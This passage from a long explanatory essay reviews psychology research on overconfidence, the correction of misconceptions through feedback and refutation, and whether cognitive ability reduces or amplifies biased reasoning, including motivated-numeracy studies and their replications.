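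Which cases people should check also depends on which mistake would be worse. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check those who seemed competent, while a doctor who fears missing an infectious disease should check patients who seemed healthy.

Klayman and Ha report that in 1980 Tweney and co-workers kept Wason's rule but called sets in increasing order DAX and all others MED. Participants now looked for two rules and made positive tests of each. They succeeded much more often, although they tested even fewer sets that they expected not to be DAX. Looking for the MED rule gave them a reason to try sets they would otherwise have ignored. *Teaching by examples* (1995), a study of 96 people, also found that participants often produced negative examples and evidence against a rule. It concluded that people do badly at discovering rules because they do not think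 of alternatives, and that they can use contrary evidence when they have it.

### Beliefs held for years

Wason's students gave up their wrong rules within the hour or ran out of time, and nothing else depended on their answers. Someone who has held a belief for years has usually drawn other conclusions from it, acted on it and perhaps taught it to others. An hour-long experiment can't show whether this makes the belief harder to abandon, or whether people meet enough contrary evidence over those years to weaken it. Only the children with the blocks had formed their theory before the experiment began, and most children in Geneva outgrew it by age seven or eight without help.

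These sorting and number tasks also differ from life outside the laboratory in their feedback, which was immediate and always correct, and in having a single right solution. Wason wrote, "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences." His 19-year-old might have kept her first rule indefinitely if nobody had told her it was wrong, since every set she had tried until then had agreed with it. People outside the laboratory can also choose to stop asking some questions, while an experimenter keeps showing participants the next vehicle.

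These experiments show that a gap in what people know, a theory that has worked so far, or an instruction to explain can lead to a systematic mistake. None of them compared more and less intelligent people on the same partial rule, so they don't show whether a more intelligent person would take the mistake further or notice it sooner.

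## Experiments on confidence and on correction

A person who has only part of a rule could still avoid trouble by noticing that something is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people notice. They asked 1,261 American adults to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side, without being told that there were others.

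| | Read both sides | Read only the case for merging | Read only the case for staying separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended merging | 55% | about 88% | about 23% |
| Rating of own competence to decide (out of 100) | 81 | 81 | 80 |
| Share of other people expected to agree | 62% | 68% | 65% |

People with about half the information felt just as competent as people with all of it, though their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had. They were also slightly more confident that their recommendation was the best one (71 out of 100, compared with 65). The groups' average ratings were practically identical on a five-item scale of how adequate their information was.

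That scale is a weak measure of whether people thought they had the full story. Only one item asked about the amount of information. The others asked whether it was relevant, important, believable and trustworthy, and someone with half the facts can truthfully say yes to all of those. The researchers got better evidence by asking participants more directly how far they understood enough of the key details to decide well. Every group averaged around two-thirds of the maximum. Participants also said they still had some questions, so they did not think they knew everything.

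The extra confidence would be reasonable if the article contained every argument, since three arguments for merging and none against make a better case than three on each side. Participants went wrong in making the closure assumption that what they had read was all that mattered. Gehlbach and colleagues concede that the result may seem obvious, because participants had no way of knowing what they had not seen, but reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position.

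After making a recommendation, half of the people who had read one side then read the other. About two-thirds of them kept their original view, but enough changed their minds that 52 per cent now favoured merging, close to the control group's 55 per cent. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67. The researchers had predicted that first opinions would be harder to change. They suspect that these changed easily because nobody had held a view about the fictional school before that day.

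### One side of a lawsuit

In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), students knew they were reading only one side of a legal dispute. The researchers told them so repeatedly, and also told them that the jurors whose votes they had to predict had read both sides.

In one case, David Thornton, a union representative, had always talked to staff on the floor of a drugstore. One day the manager insisted on a term of the union contract that let the store confine these talks to a back room. Thornton refused, the manager had him arrested, and Thornton sued for false arrest. All the students read this background. The lawyers' arguments added no new facts, so a student who had read one side's arguments could easily have guessed most of the other's.

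In the first experiment, 137 students read about six cases. In a later one, 203 students watched actors play the lawyers in two of those cases. The table shows how many of 20 jurors the students expected, on average, to favour the plaintiff.

| Arguments the students had | Written | Filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

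Students also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number. With written arguments, the average width of this range was 10.4 jurors for students who had one side and 11.1 for those who had both. With filmed arguments, the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. The differences are small, but students with one side should have given wider ranges, because they hadn't heard half the arguments and so had more to be unsure about. They didn't predict more accurately either. Brenner and colleagues think confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together, and one lawyer's arguments nearly always fit together.

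Asking students about the arguments they had not seen removed most of the bias. In the last experiment, 149 students read only the plaintiff's arguments in one case and only the defendant's in another. Before making their predictions, half of them had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Predictions differed by 7.1 jurors depending on which side students had read, but by only 2.7 among those who were asked the question. These students rated the missing arguments as almost equal in strength to the ones they had, so the bias came from hardly thinking about the other side rather than from underrating it. Similarly, the children who got .97 for 5.1 + .46 knew how large a sum should be but did not use that knowledge while calculating.

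Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had similarly proposed that people become overconfident on general-knowledge questions partly because they try to justify the answer they have chosen, attending to evidence for it and disregarding evidence against it. The students predicting the juries had even less reason to do this, since they had no stake in either side.

Hearing from the other side can also backfire. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002) reports four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute. A weak case for one side often made them more confident in the opposing side, and this was more likely when the opposing case was strong and came first. Their inference can be sensible, because a side with good arguments would normally use them. But if the advocate was poor, the listener still doesn't know what arguments a good one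 would have made.

### Early theories

The students and the online participants got no feedback. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) gave people feedback and tracked how their confidence developed. In four of the six studies, participants learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were useful but imperfect guides. Participants found out after every case whether they had been right, as Dunning (2022) explains in *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple*.

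Participants began cautiously, but after only a few cases their confidence was well above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble". They traced it to theories, containing many errors, that participants had enthusiastically built on a handful of cases. Participants refined these theories when later cases contradicted them. Their confidence then levelled off for a time while their accuracy slowly improved, but later their confidence rose again.

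A beginner could easily arrive at such a theory. Suppose each of four symptoms independently points to the right diagnosis 70 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one symptom has been right every time is 81 per cent after three cases, but only 11 per cent after ten. A beginner who tracks all four will probably see one that looks infallible, and will probably see it fail soon afterwards.

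The bubble appears in the same people as they learn, which distinguishes it from the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly on a test overestimate themselves much more than those who do well. That effect compares different people at one time. Online explanations of it often include a curve of confidence against competence, but the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* points out that the curve does not come from real data.

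Sanchez and Dunning's other two studies looked at financial literacy across adulthood. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older ones and rose again late in life, while actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age. This pattern resembles the laboratory results, but the comparison is only suggestive, because decades of managing money differ from an hour-long zombie-diagnosis task in other ways besides length.

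### A little teaching

Reading can have a similar effect to a few practice cases. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) had 86 American undergraduates diagnose common illnesses from symptoms that appeared in three stages. One group got no help, a second studied a list of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the list throughout. The table gives the range of overconfidence (average confidence minus the percentage of correct diagnoses) over the three stages.

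| | No list | List for five minutes | List throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, first experiment | 12 to 23 points | 26 to 37 points | 3 to 8 points |
| Overconfidence, second experiment | 16 to 22 points | 28 to 33 points | 12 to 13 points |
| Wanted more symptoms when first asked | 60% | 42% | 60% |

In the second experiment, participants could stop after any stage, and those who had studied the list only briefly stopped soonest. This is the most worrying result for anyone with a partial rule, because a person who stops looking will not find the case the rule gets wrong.

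In the first experiment, participants who had studied briefly were about 9 percentage points less accurate than either of the other groups. This lower accuracy accounts for more than half of their extra overconfidence relative to the group with no list. In the second experiment, the groups were about equally accurate, so the difference in overconfidence came almost entirely from confidence. The third group had the list in front of them while they worked, so the experiment can't show that people who had learned more would be better calibrated.

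In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed to recognise more invented finance terms than students from a control class. A class in psychology and law had the same effect, which was still present two years later. Students choose their own classes, so the researchers also randomly assigned people to brief training in GPS or another topic. Those trained in GPS overclaimed more about it. They were also more confident about real material the training had not covered, even after the researchers accounted for their test scores.

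The researchers attribute this partly to trainees seeing themselves as more expert and partly to how people reason from what they have learned. Someone with a basic understanding of a subject can work out a plausible meaning for an unfamiliar term, and that meaning then feels like knowledge. A complete novice would have nothing to work it out from. The initial teaching in these experiments was accurate, but that did not keep trainees from going beyond it.

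### Confident mistakes and clear feedback

It seems natural to expect that the more confident people are in a mistake, the harder it will be to correct. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe expected this too when they tested it in 2001. They asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and showed them the right answer whenever they were wrong. Later they repeated some of the questions. This time participants wrote down three possible answers and starred the one they believed. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, give the results:

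| Confidence in the original mistake | Starred the right answer later | Also wrote down the original mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 81% | 86% |
| High | 87% | 77% |

The researchers call this hypercorrection. When people felt very sure of an answer, they were right 89 per cent of the time. Confident mistakes were therefore fairly rare, and the figures come only from the 23 participants who had made mistakes at every level of confidence. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) replicated the effect and found that it was no weaker when feedback was delayed. Trick questions did not explain the effect.

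Surprise appears to be one cause. In two further experiments, Butterfield and Metcalfe sometimes played a tone while the right answer was on the screen, and participants had to report hearing it. Participants missed more tones after confident mistakes, and were more likely to remember the answer when they missed the tone. Learning that they were wrong about something they felt sure of seems to have taken up their attention.

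Familiarity is another reason confident errors can be easier to correct. People tend to be confident about subjects they know fairly well, even when they are wrong, and they have often heard the right answer before. Butterfield and Metcalfe found that a question's difficulty explained only part of the effect. In general knowledge, knowing more about a subject can make people more confident in a mistake and also make the mistake easier to correct.

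### Why misconceptions survive

Benny's addition rule survived his remedial lessons, while confident errors on general-knowledge questions seem easy to fix. Part of the reason is that these questions are mostly independent of one another. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia can learn that it is Canberra and change almost no other belief. A child who believes that longer decimals are larger can likewise learn that 0.5 is more than 0.36 and still think that 0.42 is more than 0.6. Butterfield and Metcalfe tested people on questions they had already seen answered, so hypercorrection shows that people can learn a surprising answer, but not that they have given up the rule that led them to the wrong one.

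Participants in these experiments also had little reason to doubt the feedback. They could not treat it as another form of the same answer, as Benny treated the answer key, or blame a hidden magnet. After learning the right answer, they usually still thought of the wrong one too. Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, found that a week later people were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their less confident ones, but some of the confident errors had come back.

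The evidence is also narrow. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) notes that most studies of the effect had taken place in laboratories and used trivia. Unlike a wrong answer to a trivia question, a misconception in arithmetic may have led a pupil to hundreds of correct answers before anyone notices it, and the pupil will go on using it in the next lesson.

### Stating the mistake and refuting it

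A refutation text is a passage that names a common misconception and explains why it is wrong. For decimals, it might read: "Some people think 0.36 is more than 0.5 because 36 is more than 5. This is a mistake, because the 3 stands for three tenths and the 5 for five tenths." An ordinary text would explain tenths and hundredths without mentioning the mistake, and a reader could easily agree with every sentence and still believe that 0.36 is more than 0.5.

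Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 comparisons and found that readers of refutation texts outscored those who learned in other ways by about 0.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than roughly two-thirds of the comparison group. The gain is worthwhile, but many readers must still have kept their misconceptions. A writer also has to know the misconception in advance, which is much easier for "longer is larger" than for a bug that only one pupil in a thousand has.

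### Incorrect worked examples

Mathematics teachers can show pupils that a procedure is wrong by giving them a solution that contains an error and asking them to find and correct it. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier trials of these incorrect worked examples, whose results vary a good deal. Adams and co-workers (2014) used the examples to teach decimals to sixth-graders, who did better on a delayed test than pupils taught without them. A larger replication by McLaren and co-workers (2015) found the same advantage, but only on the delayed test. In both studies the examples helped pupils with high and low prior knowledge.

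Heemsoth and Heinze, by contrast, found that over 11 lessons on fractions, only pupils who already knew a fair amount gained from incorrect examples, while weaker pupils learned more from correct ones. In a study of probability by Große and Renkl, weaker university students learned from incorrect examples only when the errors were highlighted. To learn from an incorrect example, a pupil has to know the correct steps well enough to spot the wrong one, and a pupil who shares the misconception may not notice the error. Several other trials found no benefit from incorrect examples.

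In Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues' own trial, 75 Canadian undergraduates had 20 minutes to work through six fraction problems with a computer tutor. For 39 of them, each problem began with a fictional student's wrong solution, and they had to find the error, solve the problem correctly and advise the student. The other 36 just solved the problems. The table shows average scores out of 18 before and after, leaving out students whose starting scores were near the middle.

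| Students | With incorrect examples | Problem solving only |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge | 4.9, then 10.5 | 5.4, then 8.9 |
| High prior knowledge | 14.9, then 15.9 | 14.8, then 16.8 |

Both groups improved substantially, and the difference between their gains could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). The results were about 2.8 times as likely if the incorrect examples made no difference as if they did, which is weak evidence that they made no difference. Among the weaker students, those who saw incorrect examples gained about two points more. This is the opposite of what Heemsoth and Heinze found, but with only 32 students across both groups, it is also inconclusive.

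The error counts don't show that the examples helped either. Errors from following a wrong procedure, such as adding both the tops and the bottoms of two fractions, fell from 109 to 72 in the group that studied errors and from 107 to 47 in the group that did not. This difference was not significant, and some of it may have arisen because the group that studied errors left 96 questions blank on the first test but only 18 on the second, and some of its new attempts were presumably wrong.

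*Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024) addresses misconceptions more directly, because it counted errors that pupils made with high confidence. It involved 130 American pupils in grades 4 to 11 who had just got a problem on equivalent fractions wrong. Some then studied both correct and incorrect examples, some studied only one kind, and some solved ordinary problems with feedback. Pupils who studied both kinds made fewer confident errors afterwards than those who studied only one, but pupils who solved problems with feedback did just as well as those who studied both.

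Neither trial shows that marking alone is enough. In the 2020 study, no students received only marking, because both versions of the tutor coloured each answer green or red but also offered hints about procedures and did not let students move on until everything was correct. The students without incorrect examples therefore had plenty of help finding the right procedure.

### Crosses, answers and missing rules

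Feedback on a wrong answer can mark it wrong, give the right answer or provide an explanation. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015), in *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes*, compared the three across studies of computer-based teaching. Telling students only whether they were right barely improved learning, by 0.05 standard deviations. Giving the right answer improved it by 0.32, and giving an explanation by 0.49. The studies covered many subjects and did not single out systematic errors, so the figures are better evidence about ordinary lessons than about stubborn misconceptions.

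People can correct a theory by learning only whether their answers are right, if they get enough of this feedback. Participants who diagnosed zombie diseases received only this feedback, and they refined their early theories over later cases. But it did not stop them from forming those theories or becoming confident in them. Such feedback may do even less to correct people's estimates of their own ability. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* cites several studies in which the least competent learners kept overrating themselves after receiving accurate information about their skill.

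The usefulness of marking an answer wrong also depends on the problem, since a pupil with a faulty rule gets a tick whenever the rule gives the right answer. Even on a well-chosen problem, a cross leaves the pupil to work out which step went wrong. Showing the correct answer narrows this down. A pupil who wrote 179 for 207 − 128 and sees 79 can tell that the answer was exactly 100 too large, but still has to find the step that caused the error.

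An explanation can supply this, but only if it fits the pupil's actual mistake. The pupil who wrote 179 lacks only half of the method for borrowing across a zero. A general lesson on borrowing would mostly repeat what the pupil knows, and the pupil could reasonably conclude that it contained nothing new. Asking pupils to find the explanation themselves is also risky, since the people who had to explain the vehicles applied a pattern too broadly. None of these trials took pupils with the same known bug and compared only marking the answer wrong with teaching the specific rule they lacked, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much the missing rule helps.

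## Surveys of whether ability protects against biased conclusions

Trials of feedback and teaching show what can correct an error, but not whether abler people need more correction or less. Psychologists have studied that question mostly with surveys that measure people's ability and how they handle evidence on subjects they already have views about. The idea that intelligence makes errors worse combines three claims: abler people extend an error further, hold it more firmly, and are wrong more often. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other two.

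### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. Some of them read that the numbers came from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

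The right way to judge the cream is to compare rates of improvement. Of the 298 users, 223 (74.8 per cent) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (83.6 per cent), so users were more likely to get worse. Two quicker comparisons make the cream seem to work. About three times as many users got better as got worse, but this leaves out the non-users. More than twice as many people got better with the cream as without it, but there were also more than twice as many users as non-users.

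Other participants saw the same four numbers as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with one row for cities that had banned concealed handguns and one for cities that had not. The researchers swapped the column headings for some people in each group, so the correct answer linked the ban to less crime in one version and to more crime in the other. Both quick comparisons gave the wrong answer in every version. Participants also reported their politics and took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

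The task had only two possible answers, and 59 per cent of people chose the wrong one. In the skin-cream version, accuracy rose with numeracy, reaching 75 per cent in the most numerate tenth, and people's politics made no difference. Only 57 per cent of the same tenth were right in the gun-control version, where accuracy depended heavily on politics. The next table gives Kahan and colleagues' estimates of how much more likely someone who scored seven on the numeracy test was to read the gun-control numbers correctly than someone who scored three.

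| Participants | What the numbers showed | Advantage of high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | Less crime with the ban (welcome) | 32 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | More crime with the ban (welcome) | 21 points (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrats | More crime with the ban (unwelcome) | 11 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | Less crime with the ban (unwelcome) | 3 points (± 16) |

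Numeracy clearly helped people only when the right answer suited their politics, so it widened the political gap. People whose politics favoured the right answer were more likely to give it than those whose politics favoured the wrong one, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate.

Kahan and colleagues think that people stop reasoning when they like the answer. For example, a conservative might glance at the table and think it shows that the ban reduced crime. Because they dislike that result, they look again, and if they are numerate they find the mistake in their first reading. If the table instead seems to show that the ban increased crime, they stop there. The researchers add that this can be sensible for the individual, since one person's opinion about gun control has no effect on crime but may lose that person friends.

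*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that Kahan's mechanism is not motivated reasoning, because a person's politics affects only whether they do the calculation, and those who do it get it right. The children likewise looked harder at what they did not expect, spending longer on a block when it contradicted their theory of balance, and they had no political identity to protect.

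Even at face value, the result suggests only that ability can stop helping, not that abler people are wrong more often. When the answer was unwelcome, highly numerate people were still slightly ahead in the estimates, though the margins of error are too wide to tell this from no difference. The evidence that ability can stop helping is also not very precise, because the 20-point difference between the gaps of 45 and 25 points has a margin of error of 16 points, so it could be as small as 4.

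### Repeating the study

Kahan and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2013, and it became influential well before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Ballarini and Sloman made an early attempt to repeat the study with 66 students and did not find the effect. The psychologist Mark Brandt pointed out that only 1 per cent of these students were conservative, so the study had little chance of detecting how numeracy and politics combine.

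Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave the problem to 746 people, mostly British. They replaced gun control with a strict immigration policy that either reduced or increased radicalisation. People's politics affected their answers on immigration, but the effect was no larger among more numerate people. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest effect. Participants also spent about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

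Persson and colleagues ran a larger test in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). It had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024).

The most convincing test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan and one of his co-authors had argued that failed replications might be due to small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw the original numbers presented as evidence on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration,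 police accountability or higher taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy also improved accuracy, by almost the same amount for welcome answers (a coefficient of 0.111) as for unwelcome ones (0.110). The interaction, which measures whether numeracy helps more with welcome answers, was 0.002. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half of the participants were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with only 2 points for the more numerate half, although chance could explain this reversal of the original pattern (*p* = 0.089). Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and chance could explain that too.

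Published tallies of the replications differ. Connor and colleagues listed four earlier successes, one of them by Kahan and Peters themselves. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results, including Persson's. The tallies seem to differ partly because researchers define success differently. Connor and colleagues wrote that they had reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, because politics affected people's answers, although they did not find that numeracy made this worse.

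It is well established that politics affects how people read such a table. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, found this effect with a problem about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on their politics mainly when the right answer is hard to work out. If so, ability should reduce the bias, or at least not increase it, and the large representative survey fits this better than the original one does.

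### Being wrong more often

Reading a table is a narrow skill, so studies of it leave open whether more able people also do better with ordinary claims about the world. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true or false. Most people did better than chance, and average accuracy was 68 per cent.

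The researchers measured analytic thinking with the cognitive reflection test, which uses questions where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. A question of this type is "If you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in?" Many people think of "first", but the answer is second. People who scored well on the test were considerably better at telling true headlines from false ones, while formal education made no clear difference.

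Analytic thinkers also showed a slightly larger political slant, meaning a tendency to accept headlines that favoured their side and reject those that did not. It is possible to be both more accurate and more slanted, as these invented figures for two readers show:

| Headline | Called true by a less analytic reader | Called true by a more analytic reader |
|---|---|---|
| True, favours the reader's side | 65% | 80% |
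| True, favours the other side | 55% | 65% |
| False, favours the reader's side | 45% | 35% |
| False, favours the other side | 35% | 20% |

The more analytic reader has a larger slant than the less analytic reader (15 points against 10), but makes fewer mistakes on every kind of headline and is right more often overall (72.5 per cent against 60 per cent). A study that measured only the slant would make ability look harmful. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the larger slant, because the effect was small and several large studies had not found it.

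Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro-Science Beliefs*, cite research in which analytic thinkers were less likely than others to believe in conspiracies or the paranormal, and more likely to accept evolution and the benefits of vaccination. This counts against the idea that clever people go astray more often, even on conspiracy theories, whose believers often have elaborate arguments. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that, on a range of controversial scientific issues, people with better reasoning ability generally held views closer to the science, and that there was little partisan disagreement on most of these issues.

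*Exploring Meta-Reasoning Propositional Confidence in Conspiratorial Beliefs and Socio-Cognitive Polarization* (Salvi, Mielicki and colleagues, 2025) compared belief in COVID-19 conspiracies with performance on word puzzles in a small study of 100 Americans. Each puzzle gave three words, such as "hound", "pressure" and "shot", and asked for a fourth that combines with all of them (here, "blood"). Half of the puzzles secretly had no solution. People who believed more strongly in the conspiracies expected to solve more of the impossible puzzles, and they solved fewer of the possible ones. Their weaker performance is the opposite of what one would expect if conspiracy beliefs came from an excess of cleverness.

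Climate change is the best-known exception. In several American surveys, Republicans who scored higher on tests of reasoning or numeracy were less likely to accept the scientific consensus, while higher-scoring Democrats were more likely to accept it. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* points out that this research covers only a few issues. The surveys are also correlational, so they can't show that ability was the cause. Abler Republicans may, for example, follow political news more closely and so hear more arguments against the consensus.

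### Taking a belief further

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, proposed an alternative to Kahan's explanation, which is that abler people may have heard and thought more about an issue and may therefore apply what they already believe more consistently. Political identity usually goes with particular beliefs about facts, so evidence that threatens a person's identity also tends to contradict what that person already thinks is true. Most experiments had varied the threat to identity and the conflict with existing beliefs together. An able conservative who rejects a study supporting gun control might be defending a political group, or might have concluded from everything else they have read that the study is probably wrong.

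Judging evidence by prior beliefs can be perfectly rational when its quality is uncertain. Imagine two people reading a study that supports some claim. Before reading it, both think there is an even chance that the study is sound, in which case it is always right, or worthless, in which case it is right half of the time. One starts out 90 per cent sure that the claim is true and the other only 10 per cent sure. Bayes' rule gives:

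| Belief in the claim before reading | Chance that the study is sound, after reading | Belief in the claim after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 96% |
| 10% | 17% | 25% |

Neither person has made a mistake in reasoning, but they now disagree sharply about the quality of the same study. Careful reasoning created this disagreement, since someone who did not think it through might leave the study's chance of being sound at 50 per cent whatever they believed beforehand. The sceptic's reasoning also led them to dismiss the study as probably worthless. If the study was sound and the initial 10 per cent was badly mistaken, the sceptic has reasoned carefully from a faulty premise to a false conclusion.

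This defence does not excuse misreading the table in the gun-control problem. Participants had to state what the table showed, and 83.6 per cent is more than 74.8 per cent whatever they believed about guns. A person may reasonably doubt the data and still report correctly what the table shows.

Prior beliefs seem to have affected answers in Kahan and colleagues' study. For someone of average politics and numeracy, the chance of a correct answer was 26 percentage points higher (± 12) when the numbers showed that crime had increased with the ban. Political identity can't explain this, because the estimate is for a person with no strong political leaning. The researchers suggested that many people of all political views may have expected the ban not to work.

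Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tested the proposal by varying how much people could reason. Participants rated arguments for and against human-caused global warming. Some had unlimited time, while others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while reading it, which left them little capacity for thought. The researchers also asked everyone what they already believed about climate change and, separately, which party they supported.

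With more opportunity to reason, people's ratings agreed more closely with their prior beliefs. After the researchers accounted for those beliefs, extra reasoning did not increase the influence of party. Because the researchers decided who could reason freely, the result is good evidence that reasoning itself caused the closer agreement. It supports the claim that reasoning extends an existing belief to new cases, whether that belief is true or false. However, the experiment varied people's time and attention, not their ability. Bago and colleagues also accept that the closer agreement could come from sound reasoning or from a wish to keep prior beliefs.

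The evidence that *abler* people rely more on their prior beliefs is less consistent. In a pilot study, Bago and colleagues found that people who did better on the cognitive reflection test judged the climate arguments more by their existing beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people working with the table of numbers were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer agreed with their prior belief, but numeracy did not change this. The advantage of a politically welcome answer remained at about 8 points after the researchers allowed for prior beliefs, so identity, or something else that goes with it, seems to have a separate influence.

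Yu and Opfer did report such an effect among 1,000 American adults. They could not reproduce Kahan's result using political identity. When they used people's prior attitudes instead, numeracy improved accuracy much more when the correct answer agreed with those attitudes, even in the problem about skin cream. But they had not planned this analysis, and the details fit the prior-belief account poorly. In the skin cream problem, people were right 37 per cent of the time when the numbers agreed with their attitude and 61 per cent when they did not. Reliance on prior beliefs should have produced the opposite pattern. More numerate people also did worse in both versions where "decrease" was the right answer. That could happen if some less numerate people chose "decrease" whatever the table showed, in which case the result is weak evidence about their beliefs.

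In *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence* (1991), David Perkins, Michael Farady and Barbara Bushey asked people to give a first opinion on public questions, such as whether more money for schools would improve teaching and learning, and then to list all the reasons they could think of on either side. Participants with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own opinion, but no more reasons against it. The researchers concluded that people "invest their IQ in buttressing their own case".

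This is some of the best evidence that more able people extend an error further, because someone who starts with a wrong opinion and finds six reasons for it has built more on the mistake than someone who finds two. It does not show that more able people start with wrong opinions more often. Participants could also think of many more reasons against their own view when the researchers pressed them. Similarly, the students who had read one side of a lawsuit lost most of their bias once they had to consider how strong the missing arguments might be.

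### Holding a belief more firmly

A person can have many arguments for a belief and still give it up when the evidence changes. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested how much people change their beliefs when they receive new information. In their first study, 501 Americans judged how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. Half of the statements favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. After each judgement, the computer showed TRUE or FALSE, which participants knew would be correct two times in three. Later they judged every statement again.

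Because everyone knew how reliable the signals were, the researchers could calculate how far each belief should have moved. A TRUE signal is twice as likely if the statement is true as if it is false, so it should double the odds. Someone who gave a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true (odds of 3 to 7) should move to 6 to 7, or about 46 per cent. A person defending a political side would move too little when the signal is unwelcome and too far when it is welcome.

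In this study and a second one, people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test ended up closer to the correct figure and showed little sign of being more politically biased in how they updated. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that more able people hold their errors more firmly. The main limitation is that participants knew exactly how reliable the signals were. In ordinary arguments people have to judge the source for themselves, and the example of the two readers shows how a mistaken belief can affect that judgement.

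In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the tendency to think that other people are more prone to bias than oneself. Participants read descriptions of well-known biases, such as judging a decision by how it turned out, and rated how likely they and others were to show each one. Most people thought they were less biased than others. Those with higher cognitive ability did not have smaller blind spots, and if anything had slightly larger ones.

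More able people avoid some of these biases more often than others do, so their favourable view of themselves could be partly correct. But West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, which suggests that the ratings did not come from accurate self-knowledge. Someone who thinks bias mostly affects others has less reason to check their own conclusions, including false ones. Ability could plausibly make people hold a false belief more firmly in this way, but the study did not test this, since no participant had to give up a belief.

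People with higher cognitive ability may also have stronger political feelings. Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, analysed two national surveys of a total of 9,035 Americans. People who did better on a ten-word vocabulary test, a rough measure of cognitive ability, were colder towards groups on the other political side and warmer towards groups on their own, particularly if they were liberals. Disliking a group is not a factual error, so this supports none of the three claims directly. But dislike could make people less willing to listen to the other side, and so less likely to hear what is wrong with their own view.

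### Intelligence and rationality

In a separate sample of 3,498 people, Cassario and colleagues found no link between political animosity and scores on the cognitive reflection test. The contrast with the vocabulary result fits a distinction Keith Stanovich drew in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009). He uses "intelligence" for how well people can do demanding mental work when a task calls for it. "Rationality" includes whether they notice that a task calls for it and whether their beliefs then fit the evidence. Almost anyone can work out the right answer to the question about passing the runner in second place, but many people don't stop to check their first answer. Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for thinking irrationally despite adequate intelligence.

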